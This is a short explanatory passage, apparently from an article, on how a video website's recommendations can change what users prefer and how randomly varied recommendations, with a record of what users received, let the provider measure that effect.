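The provider is unusually well placed to check for this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that analysts can separate a prediction's effect from what would have happened anyway only if they have a record of the predictions people received. Random variation in those predictions also helps. The video website could recommend news to a randomly chosen tenth of its new users and cooking to the rest. In the example, 70 per cent of the first group would come to prefer news, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and the company would know that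 its recommendations had caused the difference.
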